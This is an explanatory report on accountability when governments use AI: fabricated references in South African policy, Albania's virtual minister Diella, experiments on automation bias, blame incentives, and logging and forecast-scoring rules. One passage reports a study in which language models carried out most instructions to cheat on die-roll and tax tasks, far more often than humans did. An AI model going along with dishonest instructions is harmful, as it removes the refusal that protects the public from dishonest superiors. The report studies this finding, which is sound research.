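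The Department of Home Affairs had a similar problem in the same month as Malatsi's, and its remedy combined both approaches. It suspended two officials after News24 found more than 100 fabricated references in a white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees. In *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the department announced that "AI checks and declarations" would be part of internal approval. It also hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

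Home Affairs withdrew the reference list but kept the white paper. It argued that the policy was unaffected because it came out of consultation, and because the references were added after the text was written and were not cited in it. This is a reasonable defence of the policy but a worse one of the officials, since it means that somebody presented more than 100 sources as support for a text that had not used them.

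### A redraft that outsiders cannot yet read

Malatsi appointed a seven-member expert panel in May, chaired by Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at Wits University. Each member wrote advisory notes, which a government drafting team is using to prepare the new version of the AI policy. The team includes the Presidency, the State Security Agency and two other departments. iAfrica's *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* also reports that the timetable has slipped. In May the department aimed to send the draft to Cabinet in November 2026 and open public comment in January 2027. By October, the drafters had until 30 November to submit their work to the minister, consultations inside government would last until February, and Cabinet would receive the draft by March 2027. van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*,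 confirms that public comment would come only after that.

In November, officials redrafting South Africa's AI policy told the parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it (Whitehead, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, 2026; TechCentral, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*, 2026). By then, the committee was weighing a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. The officials had an ordinary reason to be careful, because a policy belongs to the executive until the Cabinet releases it, and civil servants who describe it early may pre-empt their minister.

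Officials, the minister and the Cabinet will again see the references before any outsider does. The first draft got through in that order, and outsiders found the error. The new team is larger and has more reason to be careful, which should help, but adding readers helps only if one of them has the job of opening each source. The department could reduce the risk by publishing the reference list early, which would reveal little about the policy itself.

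### Albania's virtual minister

Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, introduced Diella, an AI system, in September 2025 as he began his fourth term. It had started that year as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where citizens get public documents. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported that Rama promised Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them 100% free of corruption. The government gave no details at the time about how people would supervise the system or what would stop someone manipulating it.

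The sector Rama chose, public procurement, has produced many of Albania's scandals, and corruption is one of the main obstacles to its aim of joining the European Union by 2030. The EU's AI Act treats many AI systems that public bodies use for decisions as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that these rules do not yet bind Albania, though following them would help its case for membership.

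The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment "ridiculous" and "unconstitutional", while Rama insisted it was constitutional. The main difficulty is that in a parliamentary system, parliament can question, criticise and remove a minister, and none of this has any meaning for a computer program. If Diella is literally a minister, it holds public power but cannot answer for how it uses it. If the title is publicity, Diella is a government tool and the constitutional problem largely disappears, but Rama and the officials who use it are then responsible. Rama's defenders can't easily treat the title as publicity while claiming that a machine has replaced corruptible people.

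Diella has done much less in procurement than Rama first promised. MIR Online reported that the government would not hand procurement over entirely to Diella. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated notice from the government's press service, the Media and Information Agency, quotes the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, as aiming to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, so this had not happened when she spoke. In November 2026 Diella presented a new model for centralised purchasing in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. None of these reports identifies a contract that Diella awarded.

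At the presentation of the new purchasing model, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which would soon join Diella and focus on a range of procurement processes. He also said that, contrary to what was first said, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen" and anyone with concerns could check it by hand. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as expecting a phase in which losing bidders want to examine every page. This is a significant and sensible concession, because it allows for the possibility that the machine gets an award wrong.

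### Can software take the corruption out of a tender?

Rama's case for Diella is that it never sleeps, needs no pay and "has no personal interests".

1. A corrupt award needs an official who has discretion over the result and something to gain from misusing it.
2. A program has no bank account, relatives or party, so a bidder has nothing to offer it.
3. If the program evaluates every bid by the same rules, no official is left for the bidder to bribe.
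4. Handing awards to the program therefore removes corruption from them.

The first two steps are sound, and Albania's experience gives some support to the third. e-Albania moved services online, which reduced face-to-face meetings with officials and so gave them fewer opportunities to ask for bribes. MIR Online quotes Andi Hoxhaj, an anti-corruption expert at King's College London, who thought Diella was worth exploring if it could help address corruption.

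The third step is the weak point because it covers only the officials who compare the bids. Other people decide what the program compares by writing the criteria, supplying the data, or running the system, which includes being able to change its settings. An invented tender shows how much power the person who writes the criteria has. The price score is the lowest price divided by the bidder's price, times 100. The experience score is ten points for each similar project a firm has completed, up to 100.

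| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €8 million | €10 million |
| Similar projects completed | 4 | 10 |
| Price score | 100 | 80 |
| Experience score | 40 | 100 |
| Total if price counts for 80% and experience for 20% | **88** | 84 |
| Total if price counts for 60% and experience for 40% | 76 | **88** |

Firm B wins whenever price counts for less than 75%, and the state then pays €2 million more. The program calculates the scores correctly and without bribery in both cases. An official who wants B to win only has to know roughly what the two firms will offer and make the respectable argument that experience matters. Anyone who reviewed the evaluation afterwards would find nothing wrong with it.

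Someone can also manipulate the system's data by leaving a failed project out of a firm's record, or bypass the system by deciding that a particular purchase is too sensitive for it. Experiments on delegation suggest that people may also find it easier to cheat when a machine carries out the act.

Automation could still reduce corruption. If the government publishes one set of criteria for many tenders before any bids arrive, journalists and rivals can watch a single document instead of hundreds of evaluations, and a losing firm could recalculate a score like those in the table in a few minutes. But anyone who biases the shared criteria biases every tender at once. Scores are also much harder to check if a language model grades long technical proposals, because there is no simple formula to apply and the firm would need a record of the reasons for each grade. Whether Diella helps therefore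 depends on arrangements that Rama has only begun to describe.

### The agency behind Diella

Diella came from the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs e-Albania and other government systems. The anti-corruption prosecutors, SPAK, are investigating AKSHI over 19 of its own tenders, with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. They allege that tenders with inflated values and prearranged winners sent millions of euros to companies connected with two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that AKSHI handles some purchases as state secrets.

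The accused include AKSHI's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi. Karçanaj was under house arrest in March, according to Radio Nacional's *E akuzuar si pjesë e grupit kriminal në AKSHI*, and later had to report regularly to the prosecutors. Police arrested Agasi in August after an eight-month search. Proto Thema's *Χιονοστιβάδα αποκαλύψεων στην Αλβανία* reports that Agasi, Karçanaj and Delibashi deny the charges. No court has ruled on them. In September a court put the head of the intelligence service, Vlora Hyseni, under house arrest and suspended her from her post. Newsit's *Σκάνδαλο στην Αλβανία* (2026) says investigators suspect her of helping an offender and disclosing secret information.

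24 Orë's *"Diella", ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* relayed a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, an investigative journalism network, that Diella was created by AKSHI, the agency under investigation. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls the virtual minister a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. This claim goes well beyond the reported charges, which concern AKSHI's ordinary purchases and include no accusation of tampering with Diella.

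The allegations bear on the argument for Diella. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that prosecutors suspect Karçanaj and Delibashi of favouring companies through unlawfully set criteria. They also accuse Agasi and Beqiri of intimidating rival firms into withdrawing their appeals. A program that applied those criteria correctly would also have chosen the favoured companies, and it could not have protected their rivals from intimidation. If the prosecutors are right, the corruption took place before and after the comparison of bids, the only stage Diella would take over.

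### Who would answer for a bad award

South Africa's failure was simple to trace by comparison. Malatsi's name was on the notice, a committee could summon him, and anyone with an internet connection could confirm the error. The public may never learn which of the drafting officials pasted in the references, but Malatsi could not say that the matter was someone else's responsibility.

Suppose that in 2027 Diella picks a firm for a road contract, and the road turns out to be bad and overpriced. A program has no legal standing to sign a contract, so an official of the public body that wants the road would still have to sign it. Rama's announcements leave open whether that official could reject Diella's choice, and on what grounds. An official who couldn't would be in the moral crumple zone, having signed off on a decision that other people had shaped. Those who wrote the criteria might work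 in another office, and AKSHI would probably hold the records showing whether anyone had changed the settings.

Rama is the obvious person to answer for the scheme as a whole because he created the post and made the promises. Parliament can ask him why he thought a machine would do better, but he can't be expected to know why it selected one road builder in one district. A losing firm needs that answer from someone who had access to the evaluation and the power to reverse it. Albania already allows bidders to appeal, and its prosecutors are evidently independent enough to pursue the head of the intelligence service, but appeal bodies and prosecutors would still need a named official to question about each award. The manual checks that Rama promised in November will let a losing firm read the file, but he did not say who would have to reply if the firm found a mistake in it.

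## Experiments on officials who receive algorithmic advice

Telangana's officials accepted software matches that wrongly linked poor families to other people's cars, but nobody established whether the officials trusted the software, feared contradicting it or lacked time to check. Experiments can separate these explanations because the researchers control who receives advice and what that advice is. They have found automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have good reason to think it more accurate than their own judgement. A rule that a human must make the final decision protects the public only if that person avoids both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

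### Dutch decisions about teachers

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, published three experiments conducted in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence they had. Some participants learned that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. This comparison does not rule out that participants deferred too much to both.

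The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence: people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The effect was about as strong with the expert's advice as with the algorithm's.

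Selective adherence can make decisions unfair even if the model treats both groups alike. Suppose a model wrongly predicts failure for 100 majority teachers and 100 minority teachers. If reviewers correct the predictions for 40 majority teachers and 20 minority teachers, the errors still affect 60 majority teachers and 80 minority teachers. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference, because the reviewers introduced it.

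The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. It again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination. That is plausible, but participants may also have answered more carefully because they knew what a researcher would be looking for. If the scandal was the cause, the effect may fade, and countries where a similar scandal never became public would not benefit from it.

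### How a risk score changes what people weigh

*Disparate Interactions*, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, tested risk scores on members of the public recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants estimated the risk that criminal defendants would pose if a court released them before trial. Those who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions. The score also led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

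Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, varied how participants received an algorithm's score. Participants used the score better when they were asked to make their own prediction before seeing it, but not when the score was explained to them. A ministry could easily ask its officials to predict first, although busy officials could learn to type in any number to reach the score.

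A better prediction also does not guarantee a better decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) distinguished how people estimate risk from how much weight they give it in a decision. In the experiments, 2,140 US participants acted as officials deciding either whether to detain a defendant before trial or whether to grant a government loan for home improvements. The researchers compared how likely participants with and without a risk score were to detain or refuse someone at the same perceived level of risk.

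A hypothetical case shows why the separation matters. A judge thinks a defendant has a 40% chance of missing trial or being arrested, and detains anyone above 35%. After seeing a score, the judge revises the estimate to a more accurate 30%, which is low enough for release. But if seeing the score also makes the judge more worried about risk, and the judge lowers the limit to 25%, the defendant stays in jail.

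Something similar happened in both tasks. In the court task, the score made people more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, it made them more cautious at every level of risk and cut government aid by 8.3%. A government loan scheme exists partly to help people a bank would refuse, so the score changed the policy without a decision by any minister or parliament.

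Green and Chen warn that the participants were members of the public making simulated decisions. They also cite an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. Professional training therefore does not always prevent the effect.

### Professionals do not always defer

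Officials often reject or ignore algorithmic scores. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed preliminary data from a randomised trial in which a US judge received pretrial risk scores in only some cases. The scores made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. In another experiment, summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), 70 national security professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than 301 members of the public. The professionals heavily discounted whatever advice they received, which would be a mistake if the advice was good.

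Caseworkers can also use scores selectively. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of US child welfare workers discussing cases. The workers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. This saves effort but makes errors at the extremes more dangerous, because a very high score based on a wrong record will probably influence the discussion.

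Staff sometimes notice errors in algorithmic advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child abuse hotline where some of the scores shown to staff were wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation. They had other information about each family, unlike a caseworker in Telangana who never visited the home.

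*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also reviews earlier findings on when people rely too heavily on a machine. They are more likely to do so when tasks are complex or time is short, and less likely when they expect to explain themselves to others (social accountability). Officials may therefore make better decisions if they expect a parliament or court to ask good questions, even before it hears any case. By the same reasoning, officials who expect no questions have less reason to check the machine, and a duty officer with two days before a cyclone has less time to check it.

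How often people receive advice also affects how well they use it. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) compared people who always saw an algorithm's risk estimate with people who saw it only when the system estimated that it would help. The first group often failed to recognise when the advice was most useful, and learned to imitate the algorithm's past predictions. The second group responded more to the advice and made more accurate predictions. People who have learned to imitate an algorithm are a poor check on it. But selective advice also lets the system's designers decide when an official receives it, and a later inquiry would need a record of when the system gave no advice.

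### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many governments answer worries about algorithms by requiring a person to supervise them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that do this. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight. Green's argument runs as follows:

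1. These policies assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
2. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably. They accept bad advice, reject good advice and, when they override a score, often make the decision worse. Explanations can even increase their trust in wrong recommendations.
3. An oversight rule therefore makes a faulty system look safe without making it safe.
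4. The rule also moves the blame for errors from the leaders and suppliers who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

Green draws a clear example of the last step from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong, in the first known case of its kind in the United States. The companies that supplied the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it. The detective deserved some blame for arresting a man without checking, but the pattern is close to a moral crumple zone.

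Green also criticises a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. The court let judges consult the score if they kept their discretion, and upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without it. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that never does. Judges who follow the ruling would have to use the score and show that it made no difference.

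The second step in the argument is the weakest because the evidence for it is mixed. The hotline staff did catch errors. Some of the evidence that people override scores badly comes from American judges who detained defendants the score would have released. Those decisions may partly reflect a different view of how much risk is tolerable, as well as poor judgement. That explanation is harder to apply to the evidence that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

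Apart from any effect on accuracy, human oversight leaves a person who can answer for the decision. Robodebt shows what can happen when a government removes the people who used to check. Green does not propose removing these checks. Under his alternative, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and win public approval before it starts. Leaders would have to defend their own choice instead of pointing to the caseworker who signed.

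### Blame for following and for overriding

Officials also have to consider how others will judge them if a decision goes wrong. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with doctors instead of officials. They gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice less liable than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce the doctor's perceived liability.

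Evidence about public officials is less clear. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports survey experiments about judges, conducted with representative US samples. Overall, respondents did not blame a judge less for agreeing with an algorithm or more for disagreeing with it, and an algorithm's advice had no more effect on blame than advice from other sources. But respondents who generally trusted elites blamed the judge more for disagreeing.

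Handing the whole decision to a machine may protect an official from blame better than taking its advice. In a laboratory experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022, *Hiding Behind Machines*) found that people who delegated a harmful decision to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who delegated it to another person. These three results make it reasonable for an official to fear that the public might punish them for overruling a computer, though they do not establish a general rule that it does.

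### Delegation and dishonesty

Machines can also make wrongdoing easier. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people to report the results of ten die rolls. Higher reports earned more, so participants could profit by lying. The first study randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine to do it in one of three ways.

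| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Machine following rules | Specified what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Chose an honest or dishonest set of past reports | About 50% |
| Machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

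A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results. Participants lied most when they could get the benefit without spelling out the lie. A minister who tells a supplier to maximise savings from a fraud system is in a similar position to a participant setting the dial. The minister never has to order anybody to cancel an eligible family's ration card, and may sincerely believe that the system won't do so. But participants could easily guess what "maximize profit" would do, while a minister may not have asked what the fraud system would do.

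Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language, and gave them to 975 human agents and to language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. People did not clearly request more cheating from machines than from humans in this task. Across this task and another on tax evasion, humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions that called for full cheating, even though refusing lost them money, while the models carried out about 60% to 95%.

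A human subordinate who refuses, or who later testifies, is an ordinary protection against a dishonest superior, and replacing that person with a model can remove it. Explicitly forbidding the specific kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders to be honest did. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. The effect of a vague goal on the person who sets it does not depend on a particular model and may last longer.

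Delegation does not always make people behave worse. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants treated others about as generously when somebody had delegated a decision to a language model as when the model had taken over at random (0.53 versus 0.55 on a generosity scale). *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* tested a game in which a group must contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a shared loss, and reports that delegation encouraged cooperation. Setting a rule in advance may make it harder to back out when the time comes to contribute, which is also an argument for triggers in disaster relief. In the die-roll study, the danger came from instructions that let people profit from dishonesty without explicitly asking for it.

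### What people in British public services described

Interviews can show how such pressures appear at work but cannot measure them. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and staff of outside organisations in Britain between June and August 2025. Much of the discussion concerned local services for children with special educational needs and disabilities, where a written assessment can decide what help a child receives.

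Participants worried that staff relied too heavily on AI and used it without telling anyone. If a council doesn't know its staff used a chatbot, it cannot explain a decision the chatbot influenced. One participant reported that more than a thousand council users a month were visiting ChatGPT, and others described staff pasting sensitive case notes into public chatbots. Official guidance existed, but one participant called it long-winded and full of jargon, and said the policy was "buried somewhere". Employers' caution could make the problem worse, because staff without an approved tool turned to unapproved ones.

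Several participants described a "liability mismatch" between the people formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to do anything about it. These participants, who work with the systems, share Green's complaint. In one near miss, a social worker asked Microsoft's Copilot assistant to summarise an assessment, and the summary contained something completely different. She noticed when she read it. A participant said that if she hadn't, the person might not have received the right care plan.

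The social worker caught the mistake in the summary because she knew the case well. That gives some support to human oversight, but summaries save time partly because workers don't study the original, and the next worker may see only the summary. One participant also saw an advantage in AI, because an employer can monitor a tool for bias more easily than a colleague's private thoughts.

Lyu and colleagues call their findings illustrative, not representative. They recruited participants partly through their own professional networks, and not all were public servants. The interviews show that these problems occur in a rich country with detailed guidance, but they don't show how often.

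### Why a careful official may still defer

A calculation like the cost-loss rule can combine these incentives. Let q be the official's own estimate of the probability that the advice is wrong. Let F be the blame for following bad advice and O the blame for overriding good advice. An official who follows the advice expects blame of q × F. One who overrides it expects (1 − q) × O, plus a burden c that every override brings, such as writing a justification or persuading a supervisor. Overriding is safer for the official only if q is greater than (O + c)/(O + F).

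| Blame for following bad advice (F) | Blame for overriding good advice (O) | Cost of overriding (c) | The official overrides only if the chance that the advice is wrong exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 75% |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 75% |
| 30 | 10 | 0 | 25% |

In the second row, the official will follow advice with up to a 75% chance of being wrong, because failing after overruling the computer is so much worse for the official than failing after following it. The third row gives the same result even though the public is fair. Telangana created that situation by requiring reasons only from officials who overruled a tag. The finding that Americans did not blame judges more for disagreeing with an algorithm is only partly reassuring, because an agency's own paperwork can make officials defer.

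The last row describes an agency that punishes staff harshly for accepting bad advice, as Detroit did after the arrest. Staff will then reject advice that is probably right. Some guidance on meaningful oversight also encourages this by treating frequent agreement with a machine as a sign that nobody is really deciding, even though staff should often agree with an accurate system. Requiring a set number of overrides would make such a system's results worse.

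A better rule would require the same short explanation whether the official follows or overrides the advice. The paperwork would then no longer affect the choice, and the threshold would return to 50% if the blame is equal. Staff may write the same sentence every time, so somebody would have to check a sample against the case files. The calculation also assumes that both mistakes do equal harm. Where a missed flood is far worse than a needless evacuation, the official should override reassuring advice much more readily than an alarming forecast.

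Leaders and the officials who sign decisions face different incentives. A leader can set a broad goal, take credit for the savings and point to human oversight when something goes wrong. The official, who did not choose the goal, finds it safest to accept the system's recommendation. This can produce a harmful policy that nobody stated, signed by an official who privately doubted it.

### Carrying these results to weaker states

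These participants came mostly from the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, which differ in how far people trust the state but all have working courts and a free press. None of the studies tested officials in a poor country. Some recent experiments have replaced online volunteers with people closer to real decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the US Military Academy with the general public, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions. Neither setting is much like a district office with one computer and an unreliable connection. The studies of judges and caseworkers tested scores, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a chatbot also drafts the reasons.

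Experience with AI probably affects how people respond to its advice as much as nationality does. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in national security. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. If officials follow the same pattern, a one-day course could make them rely on AI more without making them better at judging it.

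Some findings should carry over fairly well to weak administrations, where time pressure and a lack of other information are common. Both make it harder to catch a machine's errors. The effect of accountability is likely to carry over too, which would put weak states at a disadvantage because their officials can expect questions from fewer forums. Selective adherence may occur wherever officials hold strong stereotypes, but the groups they stereotype will differ, so a Dutch test of ethnic bias would need local versions for caste, clan or region.

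The results on blame are the hardest to transfer to other settings. Where people suspect officials of taking bribes, an official who overrules a computer to give a family a ration card may look corrupt even if the family qualifies. Distrust would then raise O and make deference safer. But if people think the government rigged the computer, an official who overrules it may win their approval. The American finding that people who trust elites blamed judges more for disagreeing suggests that trust affects blame, but it doesn't show in which direction it would do so in Derna or Hyderabad.

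Before buying a system, a government could run two tests at modest cost. In the first, it would give a few hundred of its own officials past cases with known outcomes, include some deliberately wrong advice, and compare their decisions with and without the advice. This would show whether the officials who are supposed to catch errors do so. In the second, it would ask residents whom they would blame in each situation, which would show whether officials have reason to fear trying to catch errors.

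## Rules and institutions that keep decision-makers answerable

Even when a government knows how its officials treat AI advice, it still has to settle who decides, what they must write down and who can question them afterwards. Most of the rules and institutions for doing this are older than AI. Some cost almost nothing, but others depend on an independent auditor, a working court or a reliable archive, and a state without these has to find a substitute.

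### Naming who decides

A law on warnings can name the office that decides, the deputy who steps in and the deadline for a decision. In Valencia, the high court could assign the duty to protect the public to the regional minister, Pradas, because she chaired the emergency committee. The Philippine law on imminent disasters names the officials who may declare an emergency but does not require any of them to consider doing so.

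A stricter rule would require the named official to record a decision whenever a forecast passes an agreed level, even if the decision is to wait or do nothing. An official who failed to record one would have broken the rule whether or not anyone died. Notaro proposed this kind of procedural offence after L'Aquila.

Some governments cannot pass such a law, and Libya's rival governments might each pass a different one. In either case, agencies can sign a protocol instead. The Red Cross validation committee made its funding conditional on a protocol, which gave participants a reason to follow it. But a protocol binds only those who sign it, so a mayor who does not sign does not have to explain their decisions to anyone.

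### Written reasons and logs

The record of a decision can be short. It needs the forecast as the official saw it, the model's version and data, the agreed action level, the decision, and a sentence or two on why the official followed or overrode the forecast. The version matters because suppliers change their models, so an inquiry that runs this year's model on last year's storm may get a forecast the official never saw.

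Lim (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*, describes a pilot of Climate RADAR, a system that uses a language model to turn flood and heatwave data into advice for residents, volunteers and city staff. The staff asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong. The system logged the time, model version and data sources of every recommendation, and staff rated their trust at an average of 4.4 out of 5.

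It is hard to say how much the log contributed. Average trust rose from 3.4 with the usual tools to 4.4 with Climate RADAR, but the new system also gave clearer and more personal advice, and Lim is the report's only author. A log makes mistakes traceable but doesn't resolve the staff's question. High trust is also an ambiguous result, because people whom the log reassures may check the advice less.

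Lim's design requires an operator to approve a citywide siren or the opening of shelters and to record the reasons. It provides less accountability for smaller steps, which the system can take alone if its estimates of uncertainty and possible harm are low enough. Whoever sets those limits decides which messages go out without anyone reading them first, so the log should name that person too.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies keep a fuller record, called a Model and System Dossier. It would document the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each AI system behind an official action, and courts would review it with the rest of the agency's evidence. If an update in effect changed the rule the system applied, the agency would have to go through a new public procedure. Judges would also defer more to agencies that had audited their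 systems to a set standard.

Caputo acknowledges that paperwork can defeat its own purpose. A recent revision of the American limit on fine particle pollution changed one number, but it took three years and came with a 200-page preamble. Caputo expects the dossier to take less work than this example suggests because one evaluation of a system can serve many decisions. The proposal is untested, and it needs judges who can tell a serious audit from a token one. A ministry with few lawyers could start with a two-page dossier for each system and a rule against using a new version until someone has updated its dossier.

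An agency can't log the use of AI tools it doesn't know about. In a World Bank survey, none of the 12 low-income governments that replied had organisation-wide licences for generative AI, and only 17% of the low- and lower-middle-income respondents had formal guidelines for it. Officials in such governments are likely to use public chatbots, which leave the agency no audit trail.

Where computer records are unreliable, officials can record AI forecasts and advice on a numbered paper form and photograph the screen, as long as they send a copy outside the agency the same day. The World Bank recommends records that nobody can alter or delete, but an agency under investigation has a strong reason to get rid of its own file, so a university or the national audit office could keep the duplicate.

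### Scoring forecasts and the officials who use them

The Brier score, which ForecastBench uses to compare language models with people, works equally well for a flood agency's forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens is off by 0.3 and scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A forecast of 20% for an event that does not happen scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

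Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome encourages honesty. Suppose a forecaster privately thinks a flood is 70% likely, and lower scores are better. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% to look decisive gives 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. In general, if the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. If the agency used the plain difference instead of its square, saying 100% would score better than saying 70%, with 0.30 against 0.42.

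Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting the probabilities they believe. Thompson and Gibbins recommend proper scores for early-action schemes and warn that a common measure, root-mean-square error, favours smooth forecasts that miss extremes. Their warning probably applies to the scores Google reports for its river forecasts, which are also based on squared errors in the flow rather than on the probability of a flood.

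An agency can also score its officials' forecasts if they write down their estimates before seeing the model's. In this invented example, an official and a model each forecast four possible floods.

| Did it flood? | Model's forecast | Official's own estimate | Model's score | Official's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70% | 40% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| No | 20% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| No | 60% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.04 |
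| Yes | 30% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.245 | 0.165 |

The official did better than the model, perhaps because the official knew which drains were blocked. Four forecasts are very weak evidence, but a few hundred could show whether officials improve on the model and for which rivers. That would be much better evidence about human oversight than a count of how often officials overrode the model. Publishing individual scores too early would probably lead officials to copy the model, so an agency might start by showing each official only their own scores.

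A score also needs a benchmark. If a river floods in 5% of weeks, a forecaster who says 5% every week scores 0.0475, which looks excellent but doesn't help anyone decide when to evacuate. The score also doesn't reflect the threshold for action. In a week without a flood, forecasts of 15% and 25% score about 0.02 and 0.06, but only the second would trigger an evacuation if the threshold were 20%. An agency should therefore publish its false alarms and missed events alongside the score. Neither the score nor these counts are a fair test when acting on the forecast changes the outcome, as when mediators are sent to prevent violence.

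Somebody has to record what happened, including where the model predicted nothing. Thompson and Gibbins suggest that agencies agree on a short list of measures for each hazard and publish comparisons of the available forecasts. One university or regional weather centre could do this for several governments. Where a river has no gauge, volunteers can mark how high the water came, a crude method but enough to show whether the river flooded.

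### Committees and automatic triggers

A committee that decides when a danger appears can explain its own decision, but when a trigger is automatic, the people who set the threshold have to explain it. The Start Fund's committee, for example, has acted on a possible disease outbreak in Madagascar. According to Thompson and Gibbins, it stays accountable by rotating its members, keeping them representative of the charities it serves and making its decisions transparent.

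They also warn about biases in group decisions. Rotation adds another difficulty, because the members who turned down a request may have left by the time anyone asks why. Minutes that give each member's vote and reasons would help, if someone writes them at the time. The formal minutes of the L'Aquila meeting are dated the day of the earthquake, six days after the experts met.

Preset triggers make a scheme easier to insure. The charities behind the Start Fund also run Start Ready, a pool that uses such triggers. They can insure the pool against too many payouts in one year.

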